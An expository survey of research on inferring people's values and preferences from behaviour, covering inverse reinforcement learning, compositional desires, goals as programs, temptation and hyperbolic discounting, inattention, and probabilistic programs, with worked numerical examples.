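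Time and fuel are easy to measure, but how far an action promotes a value like professionalism is harder to measure. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn what each value means as well as how much weight a person gives it. In the first stage, experts compare two sequences of actions on one value at a time and say how much better one is than the other. A neural network learns a reward function for that value by fitting these comparisons with the formula for softmax choice between two options, with β = 1. In the second stage, the method keeps these reward functions fixed and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's weights from their behaviour.

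The test used simulated firefighters with two values: professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. Evacuating people from a fierce fire in an unfamiliar building promotes proximity but may be unprofessional. The method recovered the weights the firefighters gave these values to within 0.002, and more than 99% of the time it correctly predicted which of two random sequences a firefighter would prefer.

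The second test used simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, with comfort as a third value. The method reproduced the drivers' routes almost perfectly but sometimes got their weights wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, and the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. This is an identifiability problem, so watching the driver for longer on the same roads wouldn't solve it. The error would matter if she moved to a city where the fast roads used more fuel, because the method would overestimate how much she avoids them.

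The conditions of these tests favoured the method. The simulated agents acted on a weighted sum of values, as the method assumes. The first stage used 7,000 to 10,000 comparisons per value, each labelled with exactly how much better one sequence was. The second stage used each agent's complete policy (its probability of taking every action in every state) instead of a sample of its behaviour. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that people's values have this form.

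People in the same society often weigh values differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. Its algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value and sorts people into clusters with different weights. It alternates between assigning each person to the cluster that best predicts their preferences and re-estimating the meanings and weights. With 15 simulated firefighters who had five different sets of weights, it usually found four clusters, which reproduced about 97% of the firefighters' preferences. With 28 simulated drivers who had 14 sets of weights, it found four to six clusters, which reproduced about 91%. The best existing method the researchers tested reproduced 92% of the firefighters' preferences and 89% of the drivers'.

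The assumption that people mean the same thing by a value is a strong one. "Fairness" can mean a balance of give and take to some people and equal workloads to others. An algorithm built on a single meaning could wrongly represent this difference as a disagreement about how much fairness matters. Even if everyone agreed on the meaning, the algorithm would learn what a society considers fair, not what is right. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), from the same group, tests a similar method on real data, but only for one-off choices, not sequences of actions.

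### Desires built from And, Or and Then

Some desires have a structure that weights can't easily capture. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Bob, who wants breakfast. He could go to a café or cook at home. If he cooks, he has to go to the shop before the kitchen, but he can buy coffee and milk in either order. Once he has eaten, the other options lose their appeal. A model that attached a fixed reward to each place would wrongly predict that, after eating at home, Bob would go to the café for a second breakfast.

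Their model builds desires out of simple goals and three connectives: And, Or and Then. Someone might want either coffee and milk or just tea, and then a scone. The model lists every sequence of goals that would satisfy this desire, and calls each one an intention. Here there are three: tea then scone; coffee, milk, scone; and milk, coffee, scone. A planner works out the cost of each sequence, and the person chooses among them by a softmax rule. The probability of some actions given a desire is then a sum over the possible intentions:

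P(actions | desire) = Σ P(actions | intention) × P(intention | desire).

The prior favours desires that take fewer symbols to write down.

Suppose an agent visits place A and then place C, which are equally easy to reach first. The goals "A then C" and "A and C" are equally long, so they have the same prior. But an agent who wanted A and C in any order would have started with C half the time. Ignoring random errors, the path is twice as likely under "A then C", so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of "A then C" over "A and C". If the agent does the same the next day, the odds rise to 4 to 1. "(A or B) then C" also fits, but it is longer, so its prior is lower.

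In the experiment, 33 people looked at 19 pictures of an agent's route on one or two days. For each picture, they rated how likely it was that the agent had each of three desires. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.92. A simpler model, which used the same desires and prior but checked only whether the route satisfied each desire, had a correlation of 0.80. It couldn't distinguish "A then C" from "A and C". People favoured "A then C" in this case, and more strongly when they saw the same route twice.

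This is good evidence that people consider what else the agent might have done, but weaker evidence that they think in terms of these particular connectives, as Velez-Ginorio and colleagues acknowledge. The three desires on each trial were the ones the model ranked highest, so the experiment couldn't reveal an explanation that people thought of but the model didn't generate. The researchers had also removed routes that didn't look rational.

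The main difficulty is that the number of possible desires grows quickly with their length. With three places and three connectives, there are 27 expressions that mention two places, 486 that mention three and 10,935 that mention four, counting duplicates such as "A and B" and "B and A". The model starts with the shortest expressions and moves on to longer ones, which is practical only if people's desires can be expressed fairly briefly.

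### Goals as programs

People also set themselves goals that these connectives can't express. One man, for example, decided to park in every space of a supermarket car park. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) represents a goal as a short program that takes a record of someone's behaviour and returns a score.

To collect realistic goals, the researchers asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants described their games in ordinary English, and could play and then revise them. The researchers discarded games that broke the rules or duplicated others, along with eight that were too unclear or complex to model. They translated the remaining 98 into programs by hand. The collection therefore somewhat favours goals that are easy to write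 as programs.

Each program must include "preferences", which describe what the player should make happen, and scoring rules, which turn this into points. It can also include instructions for setting up the room and conditions for ending the game. In a game of throwing balls into a bin, the preference might be that the player holds a ball, then the ball is in the air with nobody holding it, then it comes to rest in the bin. The scoring rule might give a point each time this happens. The setup might put the bin on the bed, and the game might end after 30 seconds. The language has terms for objects, for relations such as "in", "on" and "holds", and for order in time, such as "once", "then" and "until".

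The games reused many of the same parts. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures in the programs, ignoring the specific objects involved. The five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about physics. People mostly threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

The researchers then built a system to generate new games. One part scores how human-like a program is by adding up 89 weighted features, such as its size, whether any conditions are redundant and whether the actions it requires are feasible. The system learned the weights by comparing the 98 human games with many corrupted copies, made by replacing a random piece of each program. The other part searches for programs with high scores. It keeps an archive with a separate slot for each kind of game, which stops the archive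 from filling with versions of one good game. It repeatedly picks a game from the archive, changes it at random, and saves the result if the relevant slot is empty or holds a lower-scoring one.

A hundred people then rated human and generated games on seven five-point scales, without knowing which were which. Generated games from slots that also contained a human game did not differ significantly from the human games on any scale. Those from other slots scored 1.4 points lower than human games for human-likeness and 1.0 lower for how fun they seemed to play. One of these games combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, with no apparent reason to pair them.

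The paper's abstract calls the first group "indistinguishable" from human games, which is a little strong. Human games scored 0.2 points higher for human-likeness, with a standard error of 0.27, so the data are compatible with a real difference of up to about 0.7. The raters also didn't agree much. The system generalises well to variations on games people have already invented, but less well to new kinds of game.

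Generating goals is also a different task from inferring them. Davidson and colleagues suggest using their programs as a prior for inverse planning, so that a model would consider a wide range of human-like goals rather than a short list. A follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), takes a first step. Participants invented 394 goals for a game in which they launched a ball at various objects, and demonstrated each goal at least six times. The inference method scores every possible shot under each goal, with partial credit for near misses. It then converts these scores into probabilities with a softmax rule and picks the goal that makes the demonstrations most likely.

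There are 100 levels of power and 360 angles, so the method has to evaluate 36,000 shots per goal, which is feasible only because each attempt is a single decision. The goals are much richer than places in a maze, but the method still chooses from a list that the researchers supply, with no prior over the goals.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) searches for new programs by using language models to write candidate reward functions as code and repeatedly improve those that best explain an expert's demonstrations. The resulting rewards successfully trained agents in simulated robotics, simple instruction-following tasks and the use of Android phones. This makes the search look more practical than it did when researchers had to list every hypothesis. But the code may not match the way a person thinks about the goal, since quite different programs can reward the same behaviour.

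Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise reducing all goals to reward functions. A reward that depends only on where someone is now can't represent "tea, then a scone", because the scone counts only if the tea came first. A reward function can represent this order if the state also records whether the person has had tea. With enough memory in the state, it can represent anything a goal program can. Goal programs have the advantage of being short and readable, and a prior that favours short programs will favour sensible goals.

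Some goals are hard to represent in either of these ways. Davidson and colleagues give the example of wanting to do well in school, which has no obvious scoring rule. They suggest that a probability distribution over several programs might represent it better than any single program.

### Values that depend on other values

A program can specify one of a person's goals precisely and leave the others unspecified. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour could ever reveal, so a machine that learns from behaviour has to predict the rest. He calls this the value generalisation problem, and argues that it can be solved because a person's values are connected, which makes them predictable.

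A person can know that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom without ever having had occasion to run away from one. He can also be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either. Statistics can fill some of these gaps in the evidence from behaviour, as when Spotify uses what similar listeners enjoy to predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. They are less help with highly personal circumstances, and no help with a new technology or a type of disaster that has never happened.

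His solution is to infer values from other values. People want to avoid scorpions because they want to avoid injury, and they would want to avoid an unprecedented disaster for similar reasons. He proposes the formula

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, and r(o) is its intrinsic value, what it is worth apart from its effects. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference o makes to another outcome xᵢ that the person cares about, calculated as the expected value with respect to xᵢ if o happens minus the expected value if it doesn't.

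Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 0.20 to 0.05, and a sore arm would cost her 2. Then

expected value if vaccinated: 0.05 × (−100) = −5

expected value if not vaccinated: 0.20 × (−100) = −20

impact of vaccination: −5 − (−20) = +15

value of vaccination: −2 + 15 = +13.

Someone who is already immune has zero risk with or without vaccination, so the impact is 0 and vaccination is worth −2. A model that contained only Miriam's value of +13 for vaccination would provide no basis for predicting this change.

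The probabilities have to describe what the person thinks vaccination would cause. Miriam might think that people who get vaccinated tend to be frail, but getting vaccinated wouldn't make her frail. De Font-Reaulx deals with this by asking what would follow if an intervention brought about the outcome without changing its usual causes.

The sum can also count the same effect twice. If Miriam wants to avoid flu partly because she has a holiday booked, the −100 already includes the risk to the holiday, and a separate term for the holiday would count it again. The formula also adds up effects one by one, so, like a weighted sum, it has trouble with things that are valuable only together, such as Bob's coffee and milk.

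### Does a utility function leave out the reasons?

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have overlooked these connections because they represent values with utility functions. In his view, a utility function can record how much Miriam values vaccination, but not that she values it because she wants to avoid flu.

We can test this claim by comparing Miriam with her colleague Tom, who doesn't mind flu but whose employer offers a vaccination bonus worth 15 to him. His arm will hurt as much as hers, so vaccination is worth +13 to him too. If both then learn that the vaccine doesn't work against this year's strain, its value falls to −2 for Miriam but stays at +13 for Tom. A utility function that covers only "vaccinated" and "not vaccinated" has the same numbers for both of them and can't predict this difference, so the claim is right to that extent.

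A model can instead use a more detailed utility function. If the outcomes also specify whether a person gets flu, a sore arm or a bonus, Miriam's utility function assigns −100 to flu and Tom's assigns 15 to the bonus. Combined with a world model, which represents what each person believes causes what, these functions give vaccination a value of +13 for both people at first and the correct values after the news. The reason each person values vaccination can be worked out from the utility function and the world model together, but not from either alone.

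An ordinary planner already does this calculation. It gives Miriam a total of −7 if she is vaccinated (−2 for her arm and −5 for the remaining risk) and −20 if she isn't. De Font-Reaulx points out that his formula differs from such totals because it counts only what vaccination changes. But softmax choice depends only on the difference between the totals, which is 13. For an immune person, the totals are −2 and 0, so the difference is again −2. He accepts that reinforcement learning can represent instrumental relations by using a world model, so his objection is to methods that leave the world model out or use it poorly.

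Such methods can go badly wrong. If a household robot learned that each vaccination was worth +13 in itself, it might book Miriam a new one every week. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. In its simplest example, an agent waits in an ordinary state until it gets a chance to move on, passes through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the start. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the chance to move on comes once in a hundred steps. Pursuing the goal then earns about 0.19 per step on average. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the unpleasant state +1 because it leads to something good, staying there appears to earn 1 per step, and continuing to the goal only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step,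 the lowest possible average.

They also prove that a common way of learning rewards can produce this error however much data it has. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they consider only the rewards within each clip. If people also consider what each clip leads to, and each clip is a single step, the method learns the long-run value of each state and treats it as a reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model of choice that includes the future reward people expect after the clip ends, which makes it possible to separate their goals from their beliefs. An inverse planning model has some of the same protection, because its planner accounts for future rewards.

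Modelling Miriam as looking ahead doesn't establish why she goes to the clinic, though. She might dislike flu, want a bonus or even enjoy injections. Observing her in different circumstances can help, for instance by showing whether she still goes when she knows the vaccine is useless. As with the student and the food trucks, the model also has to infer what she believes. This part of the objection is a reason to improve the evidence and the models of belief, but not to replace utility.

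The formula takes r(o) as given, which is a deeper problem for values that aren't instrumental to anything. We have to infer these intrinsic values from something else, such as behaviour, conversation or a prior about what people are like. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience studies suggesting that people compute expected values, but we can't infer from this how many intrinsic values people have or how widely they share them. His scorpion example is easy because almost everybody wants to avoid being stung. But his list of things people value also includes Liverpool scoring and the preservation of the tiger, which many people may want for their own sake. Knowing about Miriam and flu would help us predict how she would feel about a new epidemic, but not whether she would mind if tigers died out.

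## Allowing for temptation, limited attention and false beliefs

Any model of values has to connect them to behaviour, but people can act against a value for years. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit.

The softmax planner allows only for random mistakes, so it gets the smoker wrong. Suppose a model compares the hypothesis that smoking on any given day is worth 1 more to her than not smoking with the hypothesis that it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, she would smoke with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so each day of smoking multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7. After ten days, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Lowering β only delays this, because softmax choice always makes the better option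 more likely. With β = 0.1, the model reaches the same odds after a hundred days.

Such a model can still predict her behaviour very well. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecification, point out that machine learning is good at predicting what we can observe but offers less help in judging whether a model's hidden quantities are right. Errors in the inferred values matter once somebody acts on them. A shopping assistant built on this model, for example, would keep the smoker supplied with cigarettes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming rationality can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

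The alternative is to build the systematic error into the planner, so that the possible explanations include "she wants to quit but gives in."

### Temptation

Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). A larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger one, but on day 30 she takes the $100 instead.

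Most work on inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies utility by the same factor for every step of delay, so the ranking of the two payments never changes. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind with this consistency, but that extensive behavioural research suggests hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

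Suppose Alice is going out for lunch. A donut is worth 6 to her and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, but the shortest way to the café goes past a donut shop. With k = 1, the values change as she walks:

| Where Alice is | Donut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (donut 3 steps away, café 5) | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| After one step | 6/3 = 2 | 10/5 = 2 |
| After two steps | 6/2 = 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
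| At the donut shop | 6 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

Alice sets off for the café but eats a donut on the way. Evans and colleagues call her a naive planner, because she assumes at the start that she will rank the two meals the same way when she reaches the shop. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts her own future choices. Beth has the same preferences as Alice but knows that she would give in at the shop, so she considers a longer route that avoids it. If that route takes 6 steps, the café meal is worth 10/7 = 1.43 to her at the start, less than the donut is worth, and she heads straight for the donut. If the café meal were worth 11, the longer route would be worth 1.57 and she would take it, even though she would still give in if she walked past the shop.

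In the program, the naive and sophisticated planners differ only in the delay they use when simulating their later choices. Both value an action by adding its discounted utility to the expected value of what they will do afterwards. The naive planner keeps counting delays from today when she simulates those later choices. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero for each one, because she will judge rewards by how close they are at that point.

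Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, who sticks to whatever looked best at the start. In their example, joining a gym costs 1, a workout costs 16, and the benefits, worth 30, arrive one step after the workout. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than staying at home. But once the planner has joined, the workout is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive planner therefore joins and never exercises, a sophisticated planner doesn't join, and a resolute planner joins and exercises. All three have the same reward function. Somebody who never joins a gym might not care about fitness, or might care about it but foresee that she wouldn't exercise after joining.

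### Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to jointly infer the person's utilities, beliefs, k, β and type of planner (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting), since the type isn't known in advance. The prior gives equal probability to all values within a fixed range.

Alice's lapse helps show how much she values the café meal. If the donut is worth 6 and k = 1, she sets off for the café only if the meal is worth more than 9, and gives in at the shop only if it is worth less than 18. Since she did both, the model implies that the meal is worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the donut. If she had walked straight past the shop to the café, the model would have implied only that the meal was worth more than 18. Chan, Critch and Dragan argue more generally that irrational behaviour can carry extra information about what someone wants, provided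 the model of the irrationality is correct.

The map that Evans and colleagues used also has a second, identical branch of the donut shop closer to the start, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that Alice wanted a donut all along. If she had, she would have gone to the closer branch. Her path is therefore inefficient whichever meal she prefers, so either she is a naive planner or her choices are very noisy.

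False beliefs add more possible explanations for a choice. Beth's longer route to the café also leads towards a noodle shop, which is closed. She might be avoiding the donuts, or she might have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. If she knew that the shop was closed, her path is no evidence of how much she likes noodles, so the model has to consider her beliefs and desires together, as with the student and the food trucks.

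Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted utilities, 10 for the café and 6 for the donut, as Alice's real preferences. This treats her view from a distance as correct and her view at the counter as a lapse. Many people would agree, but the researchers assumed this rather than inferring it from her behaviour. A perfectly patient person could also show a hyperbolic pattern if she found distant events harder to picture and so estimated their value more cautiously.

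The researchers tested the model against people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people rated possible explanations for a walk like Alice's or Beth's on a three-point scale. They had already seen two trips that suggested the walker preferred the café, and they knew that she had accurate information about the restaurants. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it, and lower ratings to others, such as a taste for variety or for long walks. This shows that people accept temptation as an explanation when they already know what someone prefers, but here the two earlier trips had largely established that preference.

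In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier trips, and the walkers might have been misinformed. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". False beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common than temptation. One participant suggested that the walker didn't know there was a closer donut shop. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, such as 9 to 18 in the example above. People and the model had the same top three explanations, but this is a loose match because there were only four categories, including "other".

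The third experiment is the closest to the smoker's case. Fifty people saw the same walker make three trips. She ate at the donut chain twice and at the café once, on the trip when she took Beth's long way round. A rule that people prefer what they choose most often would imply that she preferred the donuts. So would a model without temptation, which can only treat the long walk as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants said that she did.

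The paper describes this as a majority, but its reported 95% margin of 7 points is wide enough to include an even split. That margin is probably too small, because with one yes-or-no answer from each of 50 people, 7 points is about one standard error and the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points.

The result is evidence against the idea that observers simply go by frequency, since far fewer than half should then have chosen the café. But it doesn't show that most people infer a preference for the café, and guessing would also produce an even split. The similarity of 59% and 54% isn't strong evidence for the model either, because 59% is the model's degree of confidence and 54% is a share of people. If everybody reasoned exactly as the model does, the share could be 100%, because a person who was 59% confident would answer "café".

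None of the experiments could check whether the inferred preferences were true, because Alice and Beth are fictional. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for future work.

### Things a person failed to notice

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that infers both what a person wants and what she has noticed. In the paper's example, a person standing in a bike lane may not have noticed that it is one. A model that assumes she has noticed might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

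The test used mazes with large blocks that walkers have to go around. Some blocks have lighter squares, called notches, which walkers can pass through if they notice them. In the hardest case, a walker prefers a pink goal to a yellow one but hasn't noticed the notches. She can reach the pink goal without them in only one of three mazes, so she goes to pink once and yellow twice. A standard model assigned a high probability to her preferring yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred that she preferred pink and had overlooked the notches.

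Of 100 participants who saw the same paths, 70% gave the right answer in this case, and 98% or 99% did in the other three. Participants' judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the standard one. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, so the one hard case accounts for most of the difference. The instructions had told participants that people might not notice the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it, so the experiment shows that people can combine these facts, but not that they would think of them unprompted.

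In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to driving. A driver about to overtake needs to keep track of the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked by the roadside. In their model, the driver first chooses which objects to include in a simplified picture of the scene, then plans as if nothing else existed. The driver is more likely to choose a picture that leads to a good plan and contains few objects, but the choice also depends on habit. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice automatically, while someone from southern California may ignore it.

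A weight λ for each type of object represents these habits, with negative weights for things the driver tends to ignore. The model never observes the picture, so it adds up the possibilities:

P(path | λ) = Σ P(path | picture) × P(picture | λ).

It then finds the weights that make the observed paths most likely, without using a prior.

The first test used a small simulated grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, where a driver who goes onto the ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drove over one patch and avoided the other. One with a strong bias drove over both and risked sliding into the parked cars. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and gave the model 125 trips by each. The model recovered the strength of the biases accurately for ice and cones, but less accurately for parked cars. The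 penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver biased against noticing parked cars usually has reason to pay attention to them, so the bias has little effect on how she drives.

The second test used ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless car company, with 215 simulated drivers. The model reliably recovered three habits of attention, each concerning how other vehicles moved relative to the driver's own. It needed at least 80 short trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. Although the scenes and the other vehicles' movements were real, a trained neural network drove the simulated driver's car, using a simplified picture of the scene that contained only one other vehicle at a time.

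Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who overlooks ice by inferring that she likes driving on it. They let the standard method add a reward for ice and adjust its noise and discounting. The best resulting model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also kept mostly to the first of two icy patches, whereas the original driver used both about equally. The example shows that an invented preference can't always reproduce the effects of inattention. It doesn't show how often the standard method fails, because the researchers looked for a scenario where it would fail.

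Banerjee and colleagues' method assumes that the driver's reward function is already known, so it estimates biases but not values. Rane and colleagues infer both, but only in small mazes with one feature that a person might overlook. Banerjee and colleagues haven't yet tested their method on human drivers, whose attention shifts during a trip instead of staying fixed from the start.

### People who are still learning what they like

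Someone with a new film subscription might try documentaries, comedies and thrillers before discovering that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes, because she doesn't know them yet. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from seeing what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it. They show through mathematical proofs, without human data, that the answer depends on how she learns.

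She may, for example, be a "no-regret" learner. Her regret is the total enjoyment she has missed by not choosing the best option every time, and a no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify her favourite by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the regret of an assistant that follows this rule is at most 1 more than hers.

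The observer can't learn how a person ranks the options she doesn't choose, however long she goes on choosing. Suppose a viewer picks thrillers every time. She has no regret if thrillers are the only films she enjoys, or if she enjoys every genre equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any method that infers her preferences from it must be badly wrong about one of them. If the service ran out of thrillers, the observer would not know what to suggest.

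She may instead follow a softmax rule, using estimates of her own enjoyment that become accurate over time. She then sometimes keeps choosing options she likes less, and an observer can infer how much she likes them from how often she chooses them. Suppose that in the long run she chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who uses these overall frequencies will converge on her true preferences, because her later choices eventually outweigh her early experiments. A similar result holds for decisions with several steps, but it gives the long-run value of each action, not the reward function.

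The second result sounds much better, but it depends on her mistakes having exactly the form the model assumes. The observer also has to know β, since with β = 2 the same frequencies would imply differences half as large. If she watches an occasional documentary because her brother recommends them, an observer using the formula will wrongly take those choices as a measure of how much she likes documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that softmax choice isn't a realistic model of limited rationality, because a perfect softmax chooser would need to know the exact value of every option.

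### Observers who consider only the obvious plans

Observers have limits too. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) describes a robot collecting three parts to build a key for either an orange door or a green one. The robot could have taken a shorter route to build the orange key, so ordinary inverse planning favours the green door, but people often say orange. To notice that the route is inefficient for orange, they would have to think of the shorter one, and when there are many possible routes they consider only a few that are easy to predict.

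Ordinary inverse planning considers every plan that would achieve a goal:

P(actions | goal) ∝ Σ P(actions | plan) × P(plan | goal).

Nakahashi and Yamada replace the first term on the right with P(plan | actions), the probability that an observer would predict the plan from the actions so far. Plans that would be quick to finish from the current position get the most weight. This substitution deliberately breaks the rules of probability because the model is meant to describe a bias.

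In their experiment, 47 people watched an agent collect some of the parts for an unknown product, then rated how likely each of four products was. Over nine tasks, the new model had a correlation of 0.916 with the average ratings, compared with 0.765 for full inverse planning. The difference would probably be smaller in everyday cases, because the researchers designed the tasks to make the two models disagree. Full inverse planning did worse when the agent had more types of part left to collect, and therefore more possible plans, but the new model did not.

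The new model fitted most participants better, but full inverse planning fitted some better. Adjusting the strength of the bias for each participant gave an average individual correlation of 0.738, against 0.513 for full inverse planning. Some of this improvement was guaranteed, because the researchers chose the best of eleven settings for each person using the same ratings they used to measure the fit.

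These findings make human judgement a less reliable standard for testing models. If observers overlook the better route to the orange key, a model that matches their judgements perfectly also reproduces their mistake. A model meant to explain how people interpret each other should include this bias, but one meant to infer which door the robot is heading for should leave it out, unless the robot also overlooks the better route. Evans and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using simple, familiar situations, where they assume that people are good at inferring preferences. But people are likely to need a machine's help most in more complicated situations.

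### Deciding which biases to include

Each bias allowed in the planner gives the model another way to explain the same behaviour. If we know that Alice's k is 1, her lapse at the donut shop implies that the café meal is worth between 9 and 18 to her. If k could be anything from 0.5 to 2, the range widens to between 8.4 and 30. If she might have noticed on the way that the café was closed, there is no upper limit, because she might have turned back however much she wanted the meal. If she also might not have known about the nearer donut shop, there is no lower limit either, because she might have been heading for a donut all along. With all these possibilities allowed, her walk reveals very little about which meal she prefers. Evans notes in his thesis that the mere possibility of faulty beliefs and plans makes a person's preferences harder to infer.

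Leaving out a bias is itself an assumption, since a model without discounting in effect sets k to zero. This is how the simple model reached its confident but wrong conclusion about the smoker. Choosing a particular bias is also a strong assumption, and according to *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) it can lead to arbitrarily bad results if it is wrong. For example, a model that explained all smoking as temptation would misjudge a contented smoker who had never wanted to quit.

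As with subgoals, Bayes' rule gives some protection against explanations that are too flexible. Temptation did badly in the second experiment of Evans and colleagues because it needed particular utilities to produce the observed walk. But this works only when the explanations predict different behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about fitness and someone who knows she would never exercise might both stay out of the gym, for example, and Skalse and Abate prove that even complete knowledge of a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally leaves her reward function too uncertain to work out what a consistent planner should do in her place. (More general proofs that behaviour alone can't separate biases from values come in a later section, and planners that search only part of the way in the next.)

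It therefore makes sense to include a bias when we could obtain evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. For example, we could ask Alice to order lunch the day before. If she tends to give in to temptation, she will order the café meal, because both meals are still a day away, but if she simply prefers donuts, she will order a donut. Watching her on a day when she can see that the café is open would test whether she had turned back because it was closed. Her choices about money could narrow down k if she discounts money and food in the same way.

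Without such evidence, the model should report a wide range of possible values instead of assuming one bias and giving a precise answer. The smoker may provide better evidence through her other actions. If she buys nicotine patches or asks a friend to hide her cigarettes, random error is a poor explanation, and someone happy to smoke would have little reason to do either.

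## Writing the model as a program and computing the answer

For the student at the food trucks, we compared four hypotheses by hand. If we also allow for false beliefs, temptation and an unknown β, there can be many thousands of combinations, and we have to rework the equations for every new bias. A probabilistic program makes such changes easier because we only have to describe how the person chooses, and a general inference routine then computes what the choices imply.

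### An agent and an observer in eight lines

Suppose again that the student is standing at the Korean truck and that walking on to the Mexican one costs him 3. This pseudocode covers both him and somebody watching him:

```
1  student(extra_value) = infer:
2      action = pick at random from [walk on, stop]
3      weight by exp(β × utility(action, extra_value))
4      return action

5  observer(seen) = infer:
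6      extra_value = pick at random from [0, 2, 4, 6]
7      keep only if a draw from student(extra_value) equals seen
8      return extra_value
```

The word "infer" computes the probability of each result that the indented lines could return. Line 1 defines the student as a function that takes his taste for Mexican food and gives the probabilities of his actions. Line 2 lists the actions. Line 3 weights them by the softmax rule, where the utility is extra_value − 3 for walking on and 0 for stopping. Line 4 returns the action.

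Line 5 defines an observer who has seen a student take one action. Line 6 is her prior over his tastes. Line 7 simulates a student with each taste and keeps only the cases in which he does what the real student did. Line 8 returns the tastes that remain. With β = 1, observer(walk on) gives the same four probabilities as the hand calculation.

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, in *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, give similar programs in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript. The observer's code doesn't specify how the student decides, so rewriting lines 2 and 3 is enough to change the observer's inferences. This separation let Evans and colleagues switch between naive and sophisticated planners by changing a single argument.

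We could write the same model as equations, but according to Goodman and colleagues, a program shows each step of the process explicitly and combines easily with other programs, whereas combining probability distributions by hand takes calculus. A function can also call itself, so a longer plan needs no extra code. Goodman and colleagues add that a language of this kind can express any probability distribution that a computer can calculate, though this doesn't guarantee that the calculation will be fast.

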